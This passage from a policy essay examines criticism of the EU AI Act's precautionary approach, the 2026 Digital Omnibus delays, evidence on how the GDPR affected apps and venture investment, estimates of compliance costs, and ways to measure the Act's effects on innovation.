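The US government had also just tightened its own licensing rules for advanced AI chips, to keep Chinese companies from using the chips in data centres abroad. These rules restrict a technology before anyone has misused it, so the American position is more a view about which dangers justify ex ante rules than a general objection to them.

### Industry and think tanks

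The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, attacked the precautionary principle in a 2019 paper, before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The paper described ten ways the principle undermines progress in AI. It recommended the innovation principle instead, on the grounds that most innovations are beneficial and carry little risk.

Five years later, ITIF's *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* went much further than Draghi. ITIF would prefer that the EU rescind the AI Act and start again with narrow, sector-specific rules. It admits this is politically a "non-starter", so it asks for major amendments, beginning where the Act overlaps with the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and product liability law.

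Draghi wants to exempt small companies from rules that only large ones can manage. ITIF wants equal treatment, and argues that legislators should drop any rule that is too onerous for a small firm for large firms as well. Draghi's proposal would do more for European start-ups, at least in the short run. ITIF's would also help the big American developers, but it would avoid penalising a firm for growing past the limit of an exemption.

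ITIF cites two companies that held back from the EU. Scale AI, an American data company, chose London over the EU for its regional headquarters, and Meta withheld its latest AI model from the EU in 2024, citing regulatory concerns. Both examples are suggestive, but London would attract an AI company under almost any rules, and Meta's main difficulty at the time was whether the GDPR allowed it to train on European users' data. The Meta example therefore supports Draghi's complaint about uncertain data law more than it supports the case against the AI Act.

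*Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, states the objection to precaution most directly. It describes the principle as a demand that products "must be proven safe before they can be adopted", and argues that Europe prevents the best outcomes by regulating for the worst. The AI Act comes close to this strong form of the principle only for the systems on its high-risk list.

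Much of this literature relies on Draghi's report. EPICENTER and ITIF both cite it, as does the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in its comments on the Code of Practice. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, also cites it when describing EU digital laws as precautionary and contrasting them with the American habit of waiting for evidence of harm. The report made the view respectable in Brussels, but these four citations do not independently confirm its findings.

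Companies have experience of the rules, but they also have money at stake. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, though it was still bound by the AI Act itself. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Most other leading developers signed, including some of Meta's closest rivals, so a company of Meta's size could evidently work with the Code.

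That month, more than 40 European companies, including the aircraft maker Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed a letter complaining of unclear and overlapping rules and asking the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. The letter is more telling because many of the signatories mainly use AI in their own products and operations, so they had little reason to defend American developers. But they had an obvious interest in lower compliance costs, which the letter did not measure. Mistral also signed the Code, which suggests that it objected more to the timing and clarity of the rules than to having any.

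### The pause and the Digital Omnibus

Draghi took up the idea of a pause in a speech on 16 September 2025, a year after his report. Businesses had by then repeatedly asked the EU to "stop the clock" (Kroet and Genovese, 2025), but Draghi's proposal was narrower. According to the published text, *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he called the AI Act a source of uncertainty but said that its first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications". He also thought that the Code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what. He wanted to pause only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks".

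Draghi's position is awkward for anyone who thinks precaution itself is the problem. The bans look like some of the most precautionary parts of the Act, yet he found little wrong with them in practice, perhaps because few companies wanted to do what they forbid. His reason for pausing the high-risk rules is also precautionary. Their costs are uncertain and could be serious, so he would delay the rules until someone has studied them.

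His longer-term proposal departs further from precaution. He wants to base enforcement on "ex post assessment", which would judge models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks. This would spare companies much needless work on harmless products. It would work less well for harms that are irreversible or slow to appear, because regulators would have to wait until the risk had been demonstrated.

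In the speech, Draghi treated AI regulation as one problem among several. He said that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three. He asked for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR, which he said had raised the cost of data by about 20 percent for EU firms compared with American ones. But he also pointed to industrial electricity prices, which were more than double those in the United States. Power can make up 40 percent of a data centre's operating costs.

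Talks about delaying the AI Act were already under way when Draghi called for a pause, and his speech added weight to them, writes Bertuzzi (2025) in *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, 'radical simplification' of GDPR*. According to the European Commission's *High-level conference on competitiveness* (2025), Draghi's report directly inspired 90 percent of the flagship initiatives in the Commission's plan for restoring growth. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) also links the report, which warned of unclear overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act, to the EU's push for simpler digital laws.

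The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and the EU's legislators adopted it in June 2026, less than two months before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. It changed the dates as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone systems, such as software for screening job applicants | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
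| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

Critics got less than they had asked for. The companies wanted a two-year delay, and Draghi wanted a pause until the drawbacks were better understood, but the Omnibus only sets new dates. One of the Commission's main reasons for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. That is a serious failure of preparation rather than excessive precaution, since a cautious regulator with finished standards would not have needed the extra time. The Omnibus also kept the compute threshold, the one example of precaution that Draghi had singled out.

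Raposo, a legal commentator, concluded that the Omnibus only gave companies more time. The main high-risk duties remain and will apply from December 2027 unless legislators change their substance before then. Industry complains that reform is too slow. Companies told Draghi the same in 2025, when the only proposed change to the GDPR was easier record-keeping and an extension of small-firm exemptions to somewhat larger companies. The late decision was also hard on firms that had prepared for the original deadline. They had probably paid for much of their compliance work by June 2026, while competitors who had gambled on a postponement had saved the money.

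## The defence of European rules and the evidence on innovation

Defenders of the AI Act say that some harms from AI are irreversible, that people trust a technology more when clear rules govern it, and that Europe fell behind the United States for reasons other than regulation. There is more evidence on the third claim because it is about the past, while the first two are mostly about the future.

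### The defenders' case

Liability after harm works well when a court can put things right with money. Ex ante rules are meant for cases where liability works badly, such as when a rejected job applicant never learns that biased software was the reason, or when a developer has published a dangerous model and nobody can recall the copies.

Two of the EU's own advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, made this argument in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends that lower-risk applications move faster, while "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments" get stronger testing and human oversight. It also warns against compromising existing legislation. Its abstract endorses "a proportionate, risk-based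 approach" and does not mention precaution, but the concern with irreversible harm is still precautionary. The advisers also call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for development, which, taken literally, would be close to the strong form of the principle.

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had gone further two months earlier. In her State of the Union address, she called for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential, and promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate and manage risks, but it does not limit how fast they build. The same Commission had proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software,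 so it now seems more worried about frontier models than about those uses.

In November 2025 more than 120 organisations, including trade unions and digital rights groups, signed an open letter accusing the Commission of dismantling data protection and AI safeguards in the name of simplification. Unions have a direct interest in the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers software that screens job applicants, allocates tasks and monitors performance. A fair comparison of costs and benefits would count both the money that delaying the high-risk rules saves employers and their suppliers, and the additional 16 months that workers go without the new checks.

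The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) predicts that the Act will increase customers' trust in companies that use AI, and that small firms will gain most because large ones can already rely on their brands. This is plausible, but the summary does not quantify the gain in trust, although it does quantify the costs.

### Bradford's other causes

*The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) makes the fullest case that Europe's lag has causes other than regulation. Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, names four: a fragmented digital market, underdeveloped capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and the lack of an immigration policy that actively seeks foreign talent. The United States is strong in all four areas.

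The best evidence for this view is that no European company comparable to Google (started in 1998) or Facebook (2004) emerged before 2010, when Europe still regulated the digital economy lightly. Its 2000 law on online services protected platforms from liability much as American law did, and its 1995 data protection directive was weaker than the GDPR. The Commission did not open its first antitrust investigation of Google until 2010. Bradford adds that EU digital rules have mainly targeted the American giants, which have kept innovating.

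Bradford's point about timing is a good answer to anyone who thinks the GDPR prevented Europe from producing its own Google. It is less helpful on AI, because the GDPR had applied for more than four years when ChatGPT appeared. The effect of privacy law before the GDPR is also disputed. Anupam Chander, one of the scholars Bradford is answering, argues that weak privacy law helped Silicon Valley, and the United States had no general equivalent of even the EU's 1995 data protection directive. Large companies can also survive rules that would put a small one out of business, so the continued success of the American giants is weak evidence of how the rules affect European start-ups.

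Bradford also uses the Porter hypothesis, the idea that a strict rule can push companies to redesign their products in ways that eventually prove profitable. In 2021, for example, Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Apple's advertising revenue rose sharply, while Meta expected to lose billions of dollars a year. But Apple acted largely for its own commercial reasons, and much of the revenue it gained may have come from Meta.

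Bradford concedes that the GDPR is hardest on small firms and that it is too early to draw definite conclusions about AI rules. Two of the four causes, bankruptcy law and national fragmentation, are partly matters of regulation, so Bradford and Draghi agree on more than their supporters tend to notice.

### Precaution in Europe and the United States

David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) finds, from a set of detailed case studies, that American health, safety and environmental rules were stricter than Europe's from 1960 to 1990, and that Europe's became stricter after about 1990. On this evidence, critics' usual assumption that Europe is more cautious than the United States is true only of recent decades.

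*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener and three colleagues, uses a sample instead. The researchers listed almost 3,000 risks from the literature, drew 100 at random and scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, summarise the results:

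- For about a third of the risks, the most common pattern, the two sides were equally precautionary throughout.
- For about 20 percent, one side was stricter throughout, and Europe and the United States held that position almost equally often.
- In the remaining cases the relative position changed, slightly more often towards Europe.
- Only 5 percent showed a complete reversal of the kind Vogel describes.

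The book's case studies show that Europe and the United States are both selective about which risks they take precautions against. Europe became more precautionary about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, and the United States about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, smoking and terrorism. Wiener and colleagues think Vogel picked prominent cases and mistook them for the overall pattern.

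The study's finding about the average is probably right. But a random sample gives an obscure hazard the same weight as climate change, and someone who cares most about the big political fights could reasonably prefer Vogel's cases. The scores also stop in 2004, twenty years before the AI Act. The study is good evidence against a general European culture of precaution, but it doesn't show whether Europe is more precautionary about AI. Europe is clearly more precautionary about the AI Act's high-risk uses, since the United States has no comparable federal law.

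### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018, long enough for economists to study its effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47.2 percent.

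Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that deters half of the launches also deters many apps that would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues use a model of supply and demand to estimate that the long-run benefit to consumers fell by 32 percent, not counting any gain in privacy.

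It is hard to show that the GDPR caused apps to leave the store, because it applies to any developer with users in the EU, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after it took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers left the store, compared with between 37.7 and 50 percent in six distant countries, including Japan and India. Janßen and colleagues therefore rely on timing and on differences between apps. Among apps that asked for sensitive permissions, 29.7 percent left within a quarter, compared with 15.6 percent of those that asked for none. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

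Critics of the study attribute the exits to Google, which was removing old and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. Apple's store did not lose a third of its apps. The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google's removals, because it was about as large on Apple's store. The finding on entry therefore deserves more confidence than the one on exit.

Neither finding explains why Europe is behind. If developers in Tokyo and Berlin withdrew their apps at similar rates, the GDPR may have shrunk the world's app market without disadvantaging European developers in particular.

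The research on venture capital is more relevant because it compares the EU with the United States. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used deals from January 2014 to April 2019 to measure how the gap between EU and American ventures changed once the GDPR applied. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a release from INFORMS, the study's publisher. The drop was about 31 percent for ventures that depend heavily on data, as one would expect if the GDPR caused it.

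A relative measure can exaggerate the loss if investors move their money instead of withdrawing it. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals, and ten move from Europe to America. Europe has lost 10 percent of its deals but now has 18 percent fewer than America. The researchers got similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, so such moves are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The study also covers less than a year under the GDPR, and the effects were largest in the first six months.

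A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), finds that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 percent relative to deals in American ventures. The 12.98 percent fall in deals led by EU investors was not statistically significant. American investors joined European-led deals more often, which offset part of the loss. Losing American investment matters because Europe has little venture capital of its own, about 0.2 percent of GDP a year compared with 0.7 percent in the United States. The shallow capital markets that Bradford blames and the heavy regulation that critics blame may therefore worsen each other's effects.

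### From the GDPR to the AI Act

The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, and it threatened the advertising income of many apps. The AI Act is much narrower, so it would be surprising if it led to the loss of a quarter of all venture deals. But a company whose only product is on the Act's list of high-risk uses could face a heavier burden than under the GDPR, because it has to finish the compliance work before it sells anything.

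Uncertainty is the effect most likely to carry over from the GDPR to the AI Act. Jia, Jin and Wagman think some investors held back because nobody knew what regulators would accept as compliance, and because national authorities might disagree. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, sees the same danger in the AI Act because many different authorities will interpret its broad principles.

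The AI Act's own effects are hard to identify because Europe's investment gap is older than the Act and the main high-risk duties do not apply yet. Any effect those duties have had must come from anticipation, and the GDPR gives some idea of how large that is. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the published version of the 2021 study, reports that the GDPR's effects on investment were "considerably lesser" between its adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterwards, although deals in consumer-facing ventures had already fallen by 2018. If the AI Act follows the same pattern, anticipation explains a small part of Europe's current position and most of the effect is still to come.

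### What compliance costs

Most published figures on the cost of the AI Act trace back to one study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. It estimated that compliance could add up to 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk system. The Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF affiliate, then calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years.

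CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objects that the Center apparently applied the 17 percent figure to all investment in AI, although CEPS assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. The figure also applies only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements, and most developers test their systems for accuracy regardless of the law. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

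| Estimate | Share of AI that bears the cost | Cost as a share of that investment | Cost per €1,000 of all AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Data Innovation, as CEPS reconstructs it | 100% | 17% | €170 |
| CEPS, for companies starting from nothing | 10% | 17% | €17 |
| European Commission, including verification | 5–15% | 6–10% | €3–15 |

The European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a single high-risk AI system, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Its 2021 proposal assumed that an average high-risk system costs about €170,000, so the two together would come to between 5 and 9 percent of the system's cost.

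These figures leave out the quality management system, a set of documented procedures that every provider of a high-risk system must have. CEPS estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Commission staff excluded it on the grounds that most companies making AI systems already have one, and told a reporter that including it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). A maker of medical devices may already have one, but a new company with ten employees is much less likely to. At the upper estimate, a start-up with one €170,000 product would pay almost twice the product's cost, while a company with ten products would pay €33,000 for each. An average does not show this difference between small and large companies, which is the one Draghi cares about most.

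The share of systems that count as high-risk is also uncertain. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, challenged the 10 percent estimate in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022) and asked for a substitute assessment, citing the proposal's broad definition. Legislators later lengthened the list and added the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, so the estimate applies to an earlier version of the law.

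Actual prices are only beginning to appear. The certification company BSI (2025) charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system under the Act. The Commission had expected €1,000 to €2,000, and inflation since 2021 explains most of the amount above €2,000. Late standards may matter more than assessment fees. When it proposed the Omnibus, the Commission warned that delays in standards and guidance could significantly increase compliance costs.

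The developers of the largest models have much less reason to complain. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from a non-profit that works on AI governance, estimated their compliance costs at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build a model. It assumed San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months, and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one. The analysis predates the Act's final text and leaves out indirect costs such as a delayed launch, which could easily cost more. Even if the estimate were several times too low, compliance would still cost little compared with building the model.

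### Adoption and withheld products

If European rules discouraged companies from using AI, surveys of adoption might show it. Meyers cites a Eurostat figure, published in January 2025, that 13.48 percent of European firms used AI. Eurostat's next survey put the share at about 20 percent, so adoption rose quickly while the Act was coming into force, though it might have risen faster without the Act.

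AI adoption rates in Europe and the United States are hard to compare. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, while the US Census Bureau includes them. In late 2025 the Bureau also stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. This change raised the reported rate from about one firm in ten to about one in six, a bigger difference than most estimates of how much regulation could affect adoption.

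Withheld products are easier to observe. In the best-known cases, companies or regulators pointed to other laws:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about a month in 2023 | GDPR |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after its launch in 180 countries | GDPR |
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | GDPR |
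| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in April 2025, about five months after the United States | Digital Markets Act |

Meyers writes that tech firms appear to have occasionally slowed or paused AI features in Europe at least partly because of the AI Act, but names no cases. Companies also choose which law to blame for a delay, and Apple had been fighting the Digital Markets Act in several ways. European consumers clearly wait longer for some products. The delays are weaker evidence of harm to European developers, who may even gain a few months without an American competitor.

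### Data that would separate the causes

Once the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, researchers will be able to test their effect on investment much better than they can now. Shallow capital markets and harsh bankruptcy laws affect every European AI start-up, but the high-risk duties affect only some. Researchers could therefore compare investment in start-ups that sell high-risk systems with investment in other AI start-ups, before and after the rules apply, and make the same comparison in the United States.

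Suppose European investment falls by 15 percent for high-risk AI products and by 5 percent for other AI, a difference of 10 percentage points. If the same difference in the United States is 4 points, perhaps because investors have lost interest in hiring software everywhere, the remaining 6 points are a reasonable estimate of the Act's effect. Researchers would have to classify companies by where they plan to sell, since the Act also binds American firms that sell in Europe. They would also need a baseline from before the Commission's 2021 proposal to capture any changes investors made in anticipation of the Act.

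The different start dates provide a second test. Standalone systems come under the rules eight months before AI built into regulated products, so any effect of the Act should appear in them first. For the compute threshold, researchers could look for an unusual number of models trained with just under 10^25 operations, which would suggest that developers are limiting training compute to avoid the duties.

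Measuring costs requires simpler data on what companies of different sizes actually spend, separating work they would have done anyway from work they do only because of the Act. The Commission could collect this from the firms in its regulatory sandboxes. It could also ask companies that delay a product in the EU which provision caused the delay and what they changed before the launch.
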